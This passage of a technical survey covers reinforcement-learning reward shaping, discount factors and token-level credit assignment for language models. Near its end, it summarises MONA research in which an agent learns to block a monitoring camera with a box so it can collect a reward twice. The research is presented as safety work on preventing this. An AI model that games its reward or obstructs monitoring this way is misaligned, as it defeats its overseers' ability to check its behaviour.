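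A designer can also guess V*. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals. In one task Klassen describes, each move across a grid gives a reward of −1 and brings the agent about 0.8 squares closer to the goal on average, so a reasonable guess is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

If the guess is within δ of V* in every state, the best action has the highest expected shaped reward as long as its advantage exceeds that of every other action by more than 2γδ. In the corridor the smallest such gap is 0.09, so any error below 0.05 is small enough. With a larger error, the action with the highest immediate shaped reward may not be the best one, but the ranking of policies stays the same.

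## How shaping changes the course of learning

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies but changes the rewards a learner updates from. The effect on training depends on the algorithm. In Q-learning with a table, shaping is equivalent to changing the starting values. In policy gradient training with exact gradients, it has no effect.

### Shaping as a starting point for Q-learning

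In 2003 Wiewiora compared two learners that keep a table of Q-values and use the same learning rate. One receives the shaped reward. The other receives only the original reward, but its starting Q-values are higher by Φ(s) in every state s. From the same experiences, the two learners make the same updates:

1. Let Q be the shaped learner's table. At the start, the unshaped learner's entries are Q(s, a) + Φ(s).
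2. After a step from s to s' with reward r, the shaped learner moves Q(s, a) towards r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a').
3. The unshaped learner moves its entry, Q(s, a) + Φ(s), towards r + γ max (Q(s', a') + Φ(s')). Every action in s' has the same extra Φ(s'), so this target equals r + γΦ(s') + γ max Q(s', a').
4. In both cases, the target minus the old entry is r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a). Both entries therefore change by the same amount, and the unshaped learner's entry is still higher by exactly Φ(s).
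5. The same reasoning applies to the next step, and so to every later one.

The three-state corridor is a numerical example of this, with a potential of 0.5 in the middle state B and 0 elsewhere, and a learning rate of 0.5.

| | Shaped learner | Unshaped learner |
|---|---|---|
| Starting Q-values in A | 0 | 0 |
| Starting Q-values in B | 0 | 0.5 |
| Target after the step from A to B | 0.45 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.45 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
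| Change in the Q-value of that step | +0.225 | +0.225 |
| Target after the step from B to the goal | 0.5 | 1 |
| Change in the Q-value of that step | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Identical updates lead to identical behaviour if the choice of action depends only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, because the extra Φ(s) is the same for every action and cancels. Wiewiora notes that almost all common rules for choosing actions have this property. These include the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest Q-value, the ε-greedy rule, which does the same but occasionally picks an action at random, and the softmax rule, which gives actions with higher Q-values a higher probability. With any of these rules, the two learners have the same chance of producing any given training run, so they learn at the same speed on average and have the same distribution of policies after any number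 of steps.

For such a learner, shaping amounts to choosing the table's starting values. Wiewiora concludes that designers with a finite set of states should write the potential into the table and leave the reward unchanged. The result extends to Sarsa and related algorithms that learn from the difference between successive estimates, but not to potentials that change during training. It also has no direct counterpart for neural networks, because a designer cannot easily set a network's starting output for each state separately, and an update for one state changes the outputs for others.

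### How much of Turner's puzzle this explains

Turner asked why shaping often speeds up learning while rescaling the reward does not. For Q-learning with a table, the answer is largely in the starting values. Suppose a designer multiplies every reward by ten and the table starts at zero. Every later Q-value is then ten times as large, the best-looking action in each state is the same, and an ε-greedy learner behaves exactly as before. If the table does not start at zero, multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the starting values by ten. (A softmax learner is an exception, because larger differences make it explore less.)

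A scale factor is a single number, so it contains no information about where the goal is. A potential gives each state its own starting value, which can guide exploration toward the goal. But a potential that rises with distance from the goal will usually slow learning, even though it preserves the ranking of policies equally well. Turner's remark that only shaping improves learning therefore holds for well-chosen potentials but not for shaping in general.

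Even a potential with no information about where the goal lies can affect learning, because it changes how the learner explores. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, trained Q-learning on a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end and a discount factor of 0.95. One reward function gave 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Another gave −1 for each step until the goal and 0 at the goal. The learner learned faster with the step penalty.

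The goal reward and the step penalty rank all policies alike. Multiplying the goal reward by 20 and adding shaping with a potential of 20 in every state except the goal, where it is 0, gives exactly the step penalty. An ordinary step then earns 0 + 0.95 × 20 − 20 = −1, and the step into the goal earns 20 − 20 = 0. By Wiewiora's result, an ε-greedy learner whose value estimates start at zero under the step penalty behaves like one whose estimates start at 20 / 20 = 1 under the goal reward. No state offers a return above 1, so every untried action looks at least as good as it can be. The learner therefore moves on from actions it has tried and explores the chain systematically. When its estimates start at zero under the goal reward, all actions look equal until it reaches the goal by chance.

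In 1993, Koenig and Simmons compared a goal reward with a step penalty in deterministic tasks with a goal. When value estimates start at zero, the time needed to learn a good policy from the goal reward can grow exponentially with the number of states. With the step penalty, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

### A perfect potential with the wrong starting values

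If shaping works by changing where the learner starts, its benefit should depend on where the learner would have started without it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a 25-by-25 grid. The learner had to cross from the top left corner to the bottom right and earned a reward only at the goal. The potential was V*, so the shaped reward was 0 for every optimal action and negative for every other action.

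The learner did not converge within 100,000 steps when all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, even though it had a perfect guide. When they started at 0, it converged quickly, but its performance took much longer to settle. Starting values just below 0 worked best.

This happens because of the first update. If every Q-value starts at the same number q, an action's value rises after its first trial when its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)q and falls when the reward is below that. For example, with γ = 0.95, an optimal move from a square near the starting corner earns 0 and a move back earns about −0.009.

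| Starting Q-value | Threshold | Optimal move (0) | Move back (−0.009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | falls | falls |
| 0 | 0 | unchanged | falls |
| −0.01 | −0.0005 | rises | falls |
| −1 | −0.05 | rises | rises |

The learner can tell good actions from bad after a single trial only if its value estimates start slightly below 0. If they start at 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the learner has to try each one many times. If they start at −1, even a bad action looks better than its initial estimate after one trial, so the learner repeats whichever action it happened to try. If they start at 0, an optimal action that the learner has tried looks no better than one it hasn't.

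Müller and Kudenko cancel the mismatch by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. In Wiewiora's terms, if the table's initial values are 1 too high, the potential needs to be 1 lower. In further grid tests, with a potential based on the distance to the goal, only the constant that cancelled the mismatch led to an optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

The remedy causes a problem at the end of an episode, where the potential has to be zero. When the reward was −1 per step, a table that started at zero required a shift of −20, so the agent got a bonus of about 20 for ending an episode anywhere. In some runs, the agent got stuck returning to the square where the time limit had cut off an earlier episode.

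The pattern carried over in part to neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a car must build momentum to leave a valley and each step gives a reward of -1, the learner did best with the shift the theory recommends. In Cart Pole, a balancing task, every zero or positive shift beat training without shaping, and negative shifts led to almost no learning. Matching a network's starting values exactly is harder, because its estimates for unvisited states change as it trains on others.

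Smooth potentials can also penalise small steps in the right direction. If Φ(s) is 0.5 and γ is 0.95, a step that raises the potential by 0.02 earns a shaping reward of 0.95 × 0.52 − 0.5 = −0.006. A learner whose value estimates start at zero may avoid that step until later experience corrects the estimate.

### When shaping lowers the number of samples needed

Theorists often measure learning speed by regret, the total reward a learner loses during training compared with an optimal policy. If the optimal policy earns 10 per episode and the learner earns 4, 7 and 9 in its first three episodes, its regret is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. A proof usually gives an upper limit on regret, so a smaller limit gives a better worst-case guarantee on learning speed but does not predict the speed on a particular task.

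Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, asked when a rough guess of V* reduces regret. They started from UCBVI, an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities from experience and gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. Without prior knowledge, it has to allow for the possibility that any unexplored state is worth the maximum return. Gupta and colleagues assume that the guess, multiplied by a known factor β, is at least V* in every state. Their algorithm uses the guess in two ways:

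- It makes the exploration bonus proportional to the guessed values instead of the length of the episode, so the bonus is smaller and shrinks sooner.
- It caps its own estimate of each state's value at β times the guess.

The cap can remove whole regions from the search. Suppose a state is worth 10 under an optimal policy, and one action leads to a region where the cap allows a return of at most 6. After enough trials, the learner's estimate for that action falls below 10, and the learner stops choosing it. The learner also stops visiting any state it could reach only through such actions. The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the two values.

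As training goes on, the main term in the regret bound scales with the square root of the number of states left after this pruning, so removing half of them lowers the term by about 30 per cent. The gain therefore depends on the task as well as on the guess. The guess helped a great deal in a maze where the learner started in the middle of a corridor, with the goal on one side and a dead end on the other, but much less in a corridor with only one direction to explore. Capping the values usually contributed more than shrinking the bonus.

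This algorithm, however, never uses the guess in the reward. Gupta and colleagues use "shaping" to mean prior knowledge that directs exploration, so their theorem does not directly concern two reward functions that produce the same ranking of policies.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, give a regret bound for potential-based shaping. They add the shaping term to the reward of a Q-learner with exploration bonuses and require each potential to be at least V* and at most H, the number of steps in an episode. For actions that the potential marks as clearly bad, the bound then grows with H⁵ instead of H⁶. For all other actions, it matches the bound without shaping. The algorithm also ties its bonus to the largest potential and caps its value estimates, so the improvement comes from these changes together with the shaping term.

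Wiewiora's result helps explain the condition that Φ be at least V*. With such a potential, a table that starts at zero behaves like an unshaped table that starts at or above the true values, and this optimism keeps the learner from abandoning a good action too early. Müller and Kudenko found that a slightly pessimistic start worked best, but their potential was exact, so the learner had no errors in it to discover. When the potential is rough, some optimism protects against its errors.

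Potentials learned from other agents' behaviour can be badly wrong. In Li, Zhang and Bareinboim's example, a walking robot's stable state has a value of 5.5 and its unstable state 5.0. The values estimated from the recorded behaviour of an incompetent demonstrator, who reacted to conditions the robot cannot observe, are −42 and −23. Shaping with these estimates would penalise the robot for regaining its balance. Their method instead computes upper bounds that allow for the hidden conditions. Here the bounds are 9.5 and 9.0, which correctly rank the stable state higher. In windy grids with lava, potentials computed naively from such records slowed learning, while the upper bounds led the learner to the optimal route.

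### Policy gradient: shaping as a baseline

Policy gradient methods have no table to initialise. Their updates are proportional to returns, and shaping lowers the return from each state s onwards by Φ(s), whichever action the policy takes there. At state s, the expected update therefore changes by

−Φ(s) · Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = −Φ(s) · Σ ∇π(a|s) = −Φ(s) · ∇1 = 0

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a, the sum runs over all actions, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum cannot change. The potential acts as a baseline that depends on the state, and it drops out of the average.

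Suppose "right" leads to a return of 6 and "left" to 4, and the policy picks each half the time. A single parameter controls the choice, and raising it makes "right" more likely.

| Potential | Update after "right" | Update after "left" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | −0.5 × 4 = −2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | −0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −100 | 0.5 × 106 = 53 | −0.5 × 104 = −52 | 0.5 |

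A learner that computes the average exactly follows the same path under all three potentials. Shaping therefore cannot change the speed of learning for exact policy gradient, although rescaling can. This is the reverse of Turner's contrast.

Practical methods estimate the gradient from samples, and shaping can then affect learning in several ways. The table shows its effect on sampling noise. A potential of 5 removes the noise because both samples give the right update. With a potential of −100, the learner needs 441 times as many samples as it would without shaping to average the noise down to the same level.

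Shaping also changes what a value network has to learn. Many methods train this network to predict returns and use its predictions as a baseline. With shaping, it has to learn V − Φ instead of V. If Φ is close to V, little is left to learn and the baseline is useful from the start. If Φ is erratic, the network has to learn Φ's irregularities as well. Once its predictions are exact, the advantages are the same with and without shaping.

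Shaping can change the expected update if the method cuts returns short. Summing rewards over only n steps leaves an extra γⁿΦ at the last state, which depends on the actions taken. If the potential is V*, this term lets a learner that looks only one step ahead find the right action, as in the earlier corridor example, but a poor potential would push the learner in the wrong direction. Methods that use an inaccurate value network to estimate the rewards from the missing steps fall between these cases.

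### Spreading a language model's reward over its output

A reward model usually gives one score to a complete output, which may contain hundreds of tokens (words or word fragments). Several methods divide this score among the tokens to show which ones contributed to it. Rewards are normally not discounted in this setting, so the division is potential-based shaping if each token's share depends only on the text up to that token and the last token receives whatever is left, so that the shares add up to the original score. The potential of a partial text is then the sum of the shares so far, and it returns to zero when the output ends.

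*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method, Attention Based Credit, for dividing a reward model's score among the tokens of an output. Each token's share is proportional to its attention weight, which measures how much the token contributes to the reward model's internal summary of the text. If an output scores 2 and a token has 60 per cent of the attention, that token receives 1.2. The reward model already computes these weights when it scores the output, so the method needs almost no extra computation. In three tests, including dialogue, Chan and colleagues found that training was faster and more stable, and they report that the method may also lead to better final policies.

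The proof that the method is potential-based shaping has a gap. The potential assigned to a partial text depends on the score and attention weights of the finished output. Two outputs with the same opening can therefore give that opening different potentials, so the potential is not a function of the state. The total reward for each output is still correct up to a common scale factor, so the ranking of policies does not change, but the expected update can change.

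Suppose a model writes a fixed first word and then chooses between a good second word, with a score of 1, and a bad one, with a score of 0. If the reward model puts all its attention on the first word, that word receives the entire score. Policy gradient methods normally credit a word only with the rewards from that word onwards, so the second word receives 0 whether it is good or bad, and the model never learns to choose the good one. Chan and colleagues often leave part of the reward at the end of the output, which preserves some of the signal. They also got strong results without doing this, so the extreme case may be rare in practice.

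*SCAR* (2025) criticises attention weights as only a rough proxy for importance and replaces them with Shapley values. A segment's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score across all possible orders of adding the segments. Shapley values measure contribution in a more principled way, but they also depend on later text, so the same objection applies. *RED* (2024) estimates each token's contribution from the reward model's internal representations. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), this improved training compared with giving every token equal credit.

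*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (October 2026) uses the potential form more directly. A language model holds a conversation and receives its result only at the end. The potential starts and ends at zero, each turn earns the change in potential, and the last turn earns the result minus the credit already given. This is exact potential-based shaping as long as the potential depends only on the conversation so far. *Length Value Model* (2026) discusses a potential based on the predicted length of the remaining text and recommends freezing it before training the policy, so that the usual guarantee applies.

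Other recent methods use the idea without keeping the guarantee. *PGPO* (2026) turns differences in potential into advantage estimates for models that act over many turns. *SHAPE* (2026) multiplies the advantage of each reasoning segment by a weight for each token, and *S2T-RLHF* (2026) similarly adjusts the advantage of the whole output token by token. Multiplying an advantage by a token's weight generally changes the expected update, unlike subtracting a baseline. Such methods may work well, but the shaping theorem does not explain why.

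A comparison by Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Imitation* comes closest to isolating the effect of shaping. They fine-tuned four language models on example answers, then trained them further with policy gradient. The reward for each token was the difference between its log-probability under the fine-tuned model and under a checkpoint from halfway through the fine-tuning. One version gave each token's reward immediately, and the other gave the sum of these rewards at the end of the output. Both models used for the reward were frozen, so each token's reward depended only on the text up to that token. The two versions therefore differ by potential-based shaping and have the same expected policy gradient.

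The results still differed. The table shows how often, as a percentage, a judge model preferred the trained model to the fine-tuned one on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Ties count as half.

| Base model | Reward at each token | Whole reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 | 55.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 65.6 |

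Rewarding each token also worked better on the two other sets of prompts that the judge model scored. With Mistral, the reward at the end made the model worse than before training, while the reward at each token made it better. The likely cause is noise from crediting every token with the whole sum, which includes rewards for earlier tokens that it could not affect. The training program also limited the size of updates, which can affect noisy and less noisy signals differently. Li, Vu and colleagues do not separate these causes.

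### Ten million random rewards

The speed differences can be larger still among rewards that share only their optimal policy. Sowerby and colleagues studied such rewards on a small textbook grid with a goal and a square of lava. Each time the agent tries to move, it goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The researchers drew about ten million reward functions at random, with a value between −1 and 1 for each state. The desired policy was optimal for about 5,000 of them, or 0.05 per cent.

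They then ran Q-learning on each of the 5,000 reward functions for 10,000 steps and counted how often the action with the highest Q-value was the desired one. This count can be compared fairly across reward functions because it does not depend on the scale of the rewards. The averages over 1,000 runs per reward function differed widely. But the 5,000 reward functions are only optimum-equivalent, so the experiment does not show how much learning speed can vary among reward functions that rank all policies alike.

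Sowerby and colleagues relate the differences to two properties of a reward function. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. When the gap is small, a small error in the value estimates can lead the agent to choose the wrong action. The subjective discount is the lowest discount factor at which the desired policy is still optimal. When it is low, an agent can find the right actions without looking far ahead. Among the random rewards, agents tended to learn faster with those that had a low subjective discount, though the correlation was imperfect.

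They also wrote an algorithm that searches for rewards with a large action gap at a chosen subjective discount. For the grid, it returned a step penalty of 0.0223, a goal reward of 0.6119 and a lava penalty of 1. With these values, the learner preferred the desired action in 88,364 of 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 under the textbook's values of 0.04, 1 and 1. Learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount, not the lowest possible one.

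Experiments on the 60-state chain tested rewards for intermediate goals placed every three states. Compared with using only a step penalty and a reward at the final goal, equal intermediate rewards slowed learning, while rewards that increased towards the end of the chain sped it up. Giving every state its own reward could also help or hurt, and a version with an action gap near zero did much worse than one that the algorithm had designed.

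Shaping can't change the action gap, because it shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. It can change the subjective discount, which falls to zero when the potential is V*, because the best action then has the highest immediate reward on average.

Multiplying the rewards, by contrast, enlarges the action gap without changing the subjective discount. But this larger gap need not help learning. On the chain, the action gap was 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with the step penalty, about 20 times as large. Multiplying the goal reward by 20 would produce about the same gap as the step penalty, but an ε-greedy learner whose value estimates start at zero would learn no faster. The step penalty's advantage on this chain therefore comes from the optimistic start, not the larger gap.

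## How the discount factor changes rankings and learning

The comparisons so far keep the discount factor fixed. Changing γ can reverse a preference even if every reward stays the same, so a reward function doesn't determine a ranking by itself. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 on its first step, another gives a reward of 2 on its fifth, and all other rewards are zero. Their returns are 1 and 2γ⁴, which are equal at γ ≈ 0.84. At γ = 0.8 the slower route is worth 0.82, so the quick one is better. At γ = 0.9 the slower route is worth 1.31, so it is better.

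The ranking of two routes can flip more than once as γ increases. If one route gives rewards of 1, 0 and 2.5 on its three steps and another gives 0, 3.25 and 0, the first is better for γ below 0.5, the second between 0.5 and 0.8, and the first again above 0.8. Turner uses a result by Lippman to show that, with finitely many states, the set of optimal policies changes only finitely often as γ goes from 0 to 1, so most small changes in γ don't change the optimal policies.

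Whether two reward functions rank policies the same way also depends on γ. Skalse and Abate give an example in which a learner can go straight from the start to the end or pass through a middle state. A second reward function adds 0.9X to the step into the middle state and subtracts X from the step out of it. At γ = 0.9 the two changes cancel, so both functions rank all policies the same way. At γ = 0.89 the path through the middle state gains 0.9X − 0.89X = 0.01X. If X is 100, that gain is 1, which may be more than all the other rewards in the task.

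Skalse and Abate prove that for any two different discount factors, however close, some pairs of reward functions rank all policies the same way at one but have different optimal policies at the other. The only exceptions are environments in which actions never affect the next state. This matters when a designer infers a reward function from someone's behaviour and then trains a program on it with a different γ, because the inferred reward may contain a large potential that no longer cancels.

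### Carrying optimal policies over to another discount factor

A designer can compensate for a change in γ by changing the reward. Turner proves that for any reward function R and any two discount factors γ and γ* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reward function R' whose optimal policies at γ* are exactly those of R at γ. The result also appears in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In both works the reward depends only on the state, and the construction is

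R'(s) = V*(s) − γ* · max E[V*(s')]

where V* is the optimal value function of R at the old γ, and the maximum is over actions. The proof has two steps:

1. Moving the last term to the other side gives V*(s) = R'(s) + γ* · max E[V*(s')]. This is the Bellman equation for R' at γ*, and it has only one solution, so V* is also the optimal value function of the new task.
2. When rewards depend only on the state, the best actions are those with the highest expected V* at the next state. V* is the same in both tasks, so the best actions are the same too.

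In the old task, V*(s) equals R(s) + γ · max E[V*(s')]. The new reward is therefore the old one plus (γ − γ*) times the best expected value of the next state. If γ* is lower than γ, the learner receives some of its future reward early, which makes up for the heavier discounting.

The same idea works for rewards on steps. To change γ from 0.9 to 0.5 in the two-route example above, the designer raises the rewards on the slower route's first four steps from 0 to 0.58, 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80, and leaves the fifth at 2. The route's return is still 1.31, as it was at γ = 0.9 with the original rewards, so it still beats the quick route. To calculate the new rewards, the designer needs to know V*, and so must already have solved the task at the old discount factor.

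The construction guarantees only that optimal policies stay optimal. In Turner's four-state example, the learner can go from the start to a prize state, a dead end or a side room. Once in the prize state or the dead end, it stays there forever, but the side room leads back to the start. Originally, only the prize state gives a reward, 1 per step. When γ changes from 0.9 to 0.5, the construction gives rewards of 4 at the start, 5 in the prize state, 0 in the dead end and 3.6 in the side room.

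| Policy | Return under R at γ = 0.9 | Return under R' at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the prize | 9 | 9 |
| Go to the dead end | 0 | 4 |
| Go back and forth to the side room | 0 | 7.73 |

The prize is still best, with a value of 9, but the other two policies no longer tie. A strict preference can also reverse. If the dead end gave a reward of 0.01 per step, it would rank above the side room under R (0.09 to 0) but below it under R' (4.05 to 7.73).

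### Whether the whole ranking can carry over

After this example, Turner asks whether some other transformation preserves the ranking of all policies (Question F.45) and whether γ affects which rankings are possible (Question F.46).

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) treat γ as part of the environment and ask whether any reward function produces a given ranking of policies. Once the environment and γ are fixed, every policy's return is a linear function of the unknown rewards, so requiring one policy to rank above another gives a linear inequality. Linear programming can then either find suitable rewards or show that none exist. Abel and colleagues also prove that some rankings cannot be produced by any reward function, even if the designer may choose γ freely.

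No later paper appears to answer Question F.45 in general, but an environment that Turner uses for another purpose shows that the answer is no for rewards on states. It has a start state and two others, X and Y. From the start the learner goes to X or Y, and from each of these it can stay or cross to the other. Suppose Y gives a reward of 1 per step and the other states give 0.

| Route from the start | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.4 |
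|---|---|---|
| Y, then stay | 9 | 0.67 |
| X, then Y for good | 8.1 | 0.27 |
| Y, then X for good | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| X, then stay | 0 | 0 |

At γ = 0.4 the two middle routes have changed places, and no other reward on states can restore the ranking at γ = 0.9. Every policy spends the same total discounted time in X and Y together, so the policies differ only in how they divide it. If Y has the higher reward, the ranking is the one in the last column. If X does, that ranking is reversed, and if the rewards are equal, all policies tie. The discount factor therefore affects which rankings are possible, which answers Question F.46.

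Letting rewards depend on actions gives a designer more freedom, but not always enough to preserve the ranking of policies when the discount factor changes. Consider two states in which the learner can stay or switch, with a reward of 1 for each step spent in the second. A policy is a pair of probabilities, the first for switching out of the first state and the second for switching back. At γ = 0.5, the policies (0.5, 0), (0.75, 0.5) and (1, 1) all have a return of 2/3 from the first state, but not all policies tie. At γ = 0.8, any reward under which these three tie makes every policy tie, so no reward can reproduce the ranking at γ = 0.5.

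The whole ranking does carry over if each state can occur at only one time step in an episode. The designer can then multiply the reward of a step taken after t earlier steps by (γ/γ*)ᵗ, which offsets the new discounting and leaves every trajectory's return unchanged.

Text generation is one such case, because the length of the text so far shows how many steps have passed. If developers used γ = 0.99 instead of the usual 1 and kept the same scores, an answer of 100 tokens with a score of 1 would rank above an answer of 200 tokens with a score of 2, because the extra 100 tokens multiply the score by 0.37. With negative scores, the discount would favour longer answers instead. The compensating factor would remove both effects, but it is about 23,000 for a score at the end of 1,000 tokens, so the learner would have to train on rewards of very different sizes.

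Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward delayed by T steps by 1 + kT instead of multiplying it by γᵀ. Skalse and Abate note that behavioural research finds it describes people better. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (2019) shows that if an episode's only reward comes at its end, a suitable transformation of that reward lets a learner with an ordinary discount factor choose between delayed and immediate rewards as a hyperbolic discounter would.

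### Shaping with the wrong discount factor

Potential-based shaping keeps the ranking only if the shaping term uses the learner's own γ. Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020) state this condition in *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, where they shape the reward of a simulated runner. It is easy to break the condition by accident, because a plain difference of potentials, Φ(s') − Φ(s), looks like a natural bonus for progress but is the shaping term for γ = 1.

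In the three-state corridor from earlier, where γ is 0.9 and the middle state B has a potential of 0.5, the plain difference gives a reward of 0.5 for the step from A to B and −0.5 for the step back. Discounting shrinks the penalty to 0.45, so each loop adds 0.05, measured from the start of that loop. Looping forever gives a total return of 0.05 / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.26, compared with 0 under the correct shaping term.

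In general, a shaping term with γ' in place of γ can be split into two parts:

γ'Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ' − γ)Φ(s')

The part in brackets is valid shaping. The other part is an extra reward for arriving in states with a high potential, and it can change the ranking if the potential is large enough. In the corridor, going straight to the goal is now worth 0.95, which still beats looping. If Φ(B) were 3, going straight to the goal would be worth 1.2 and looping 1.58, so the best policy would never reach the goal. The ranking flips once Φ(B) exceeds about 2.1.

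A program that raises γ during training, for example from 0.9 to 0.99, must therefore change the shaping term at the same time. Adding a constant to all the potentials is also harmless only when the discount factors match. In the corridor, adding 10 to the potentials of A and B would add a reward of 1 to every step that does not end the episode.

### Training with a smaller discount factor than the true one

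So far γ has been part of the goal, but in practice developers often treat it as a setting of the learning algorithm. They train a policy with one discount factor and judge it by a larger one, or by the undiscounted total reward. Training with the smaller γ gives the learner different preferences, but it may still produce a better policy by the standard used to judge it.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang et al., 2015) explains how this can happen when data are limited. It studies a planner that estimates the transition probabilities from experience and then computes the best policy for the estimated environment. Errors in the estimates build up with each step the planner looks ahead, so it makes larger mistakes about the distant future than about the next few steps.

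For example, a machine gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks, and the planner can either run it or take a single reward of 12. The machine has a 10 per cent chance of breaking at each step, but in the planner's small sample it broke on only 5 per cent of steps.

| Discount factor used for planning | True value of the machine | Estimated value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 16.8 | the machine |
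| 0.9 | 5.3 | 6.9 | the payment |

If the true discount factor is 0.99, the payment is the right choice, since 12 is more than 9.2. The planner chooses the payment only if it plans with the wrong discount factor.

Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the planner's loss that has two parts. As the planning γ falls below the true one, the first part grows because the planner gives too little weight to later rewards. The second part shrinks because fewer policies can be optimal at a low γ, whatever the transition probabilities are. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so errors in the transition probabilities don't affect the plan. A low γ therefore works like regularisation in statistics, where a simpler model fits less closely but is less sensitive to noise. With more data, the second part matters less and the best planning γ moves up towards the true one.

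A smaller γ also speeds up computation. Value iteration, a standard planning method, repeatedly recalculates each state's value from those of its successors, and each round multiplies the error by at most γ. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its starting size may take about 460 rounds at γ = 0.99, but takes at most 44 at γ = 0.9.

*Geometric Re-Analysis of Classical MDP Solving Algorithms* (Mustafin, Pakharev and colleagues, 2025) shows that a planner can sometimes have this speed without changing any action's advantage. Suppose every action in every state has at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to one particular state. The learner's choices cannot affect this shared 10 per cent, so it does not help distinguish good actions from bad. Removing it and rescaling the other probabilities lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.891. The rewards and the ranking of policies that start from the shared state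 stay the same. However, the method changes the transition probabilities, so it suits planning in a known model and does not give the reward transformation that Turner asked for.

With neural networks, a low γ often works badly even when the right actions are still optimal. Van Seijen and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this happens because the action gap varies too much between states, rather than because it is too small. The table shows the action gap in a corridor with a reward of 1 at the goal, measured as the difference in value between stepping towards the goal and stepping away from it.

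| Distance from the goal | Gap at γ = 0.5 | Gap at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.75 | 0.020 |
| 11 steps | 0.0007 | 0.018 |

At γ = 0.99 the gaps are small but nearly equal. At γ = 0.5 the gap next to the goal is about a thousand times as large as the gap ten steps further away. A table of Q-values can handle this because it stores each value separately. A network shares its parameters among all states, and an error of 0.01 is negligible near the goal but hides the right action far from it.

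Van Seijen and colleagues therefore have the learner estimate the logarithms of the values. Stepping forward is worth 1/γ² times as much as stepping back at any distance, so the gap between their logarithms is the same everywhere (1.39 at γ = 0.5). In their experiments, this made lower discount factors usable with function approximation. The difficulty with a low γ in such cases therefore comes partly from how the learner represents values, as well as from the preferences that γ creates.

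### Short horizons as a safeguard against reward hacking

Some developers shorten the horizon because they want to change what the learner prefers. Reward hacking can take several steps, the first of which earns nothing and only prepares for a later gain. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) designed a method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to remove the incentive for such preparations. An overseer who can look further ahead than the learner scores each action by its likely long-term consequences. The learner then maximises

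A₀ + γA₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹Aₕ₋₁

where A₀ is the overseer's approval of the present action, A₁ of the next one, and so on for h steps. With h = 1, the learner considers only the approval of what it is doing now. It can still learn plans with many steps, because the overseer approves of each step in turn.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) re-examines one of the original test environments. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns a reward for a delivery while being monitored by a camera. It can hack the reward by pushing a box in front of the camera and then scoring twice. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to this hack in 91.5 per cent of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and an exact approval score, the agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

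These figures are only a partial replication. Heath took them from the original paper's released data rather than repeating the full training, but he did reproduce the simpler version of the experiment, which computes values in a table.

The new part of the study replaces the exact approval score with a learned one. Two classifiers predict how likely an action is to belong to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the approval score is the difference between their predictions. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little optimisation. The lack of optimisation also weakens the safety result, because an agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to find ways to cheat.

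Unlike the reward changes in the previous sections, MONA changes the preferences as well as the training. The ordinary return ranks blocking the camera and scoring twice above scoring once, but MONA ranks it below if the overseer disapproves of blocking the camera. Potential-based shaping could not do this, because it would preserve the ranking that favours the hack.

A short horizon alone does not give this protection. Suppose the overseer's approval of each action equalled that action's advantage under the optimal policy for the flawed reward. This is the shaped reward with V* as the potential, and a learner that maximises it one step at a time has the same optimal policies as ordinary reinforcement learning, including the hack. The approval must therefore include a judgement that the flawed reward lacks. According to Heath, Farquhar and colleagues conjecture that MONA becomes less safe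 as the approval depends more on the outcomes the agent achieves, and that at the extreme it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

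## Adding a constant to rewards or multiplying them

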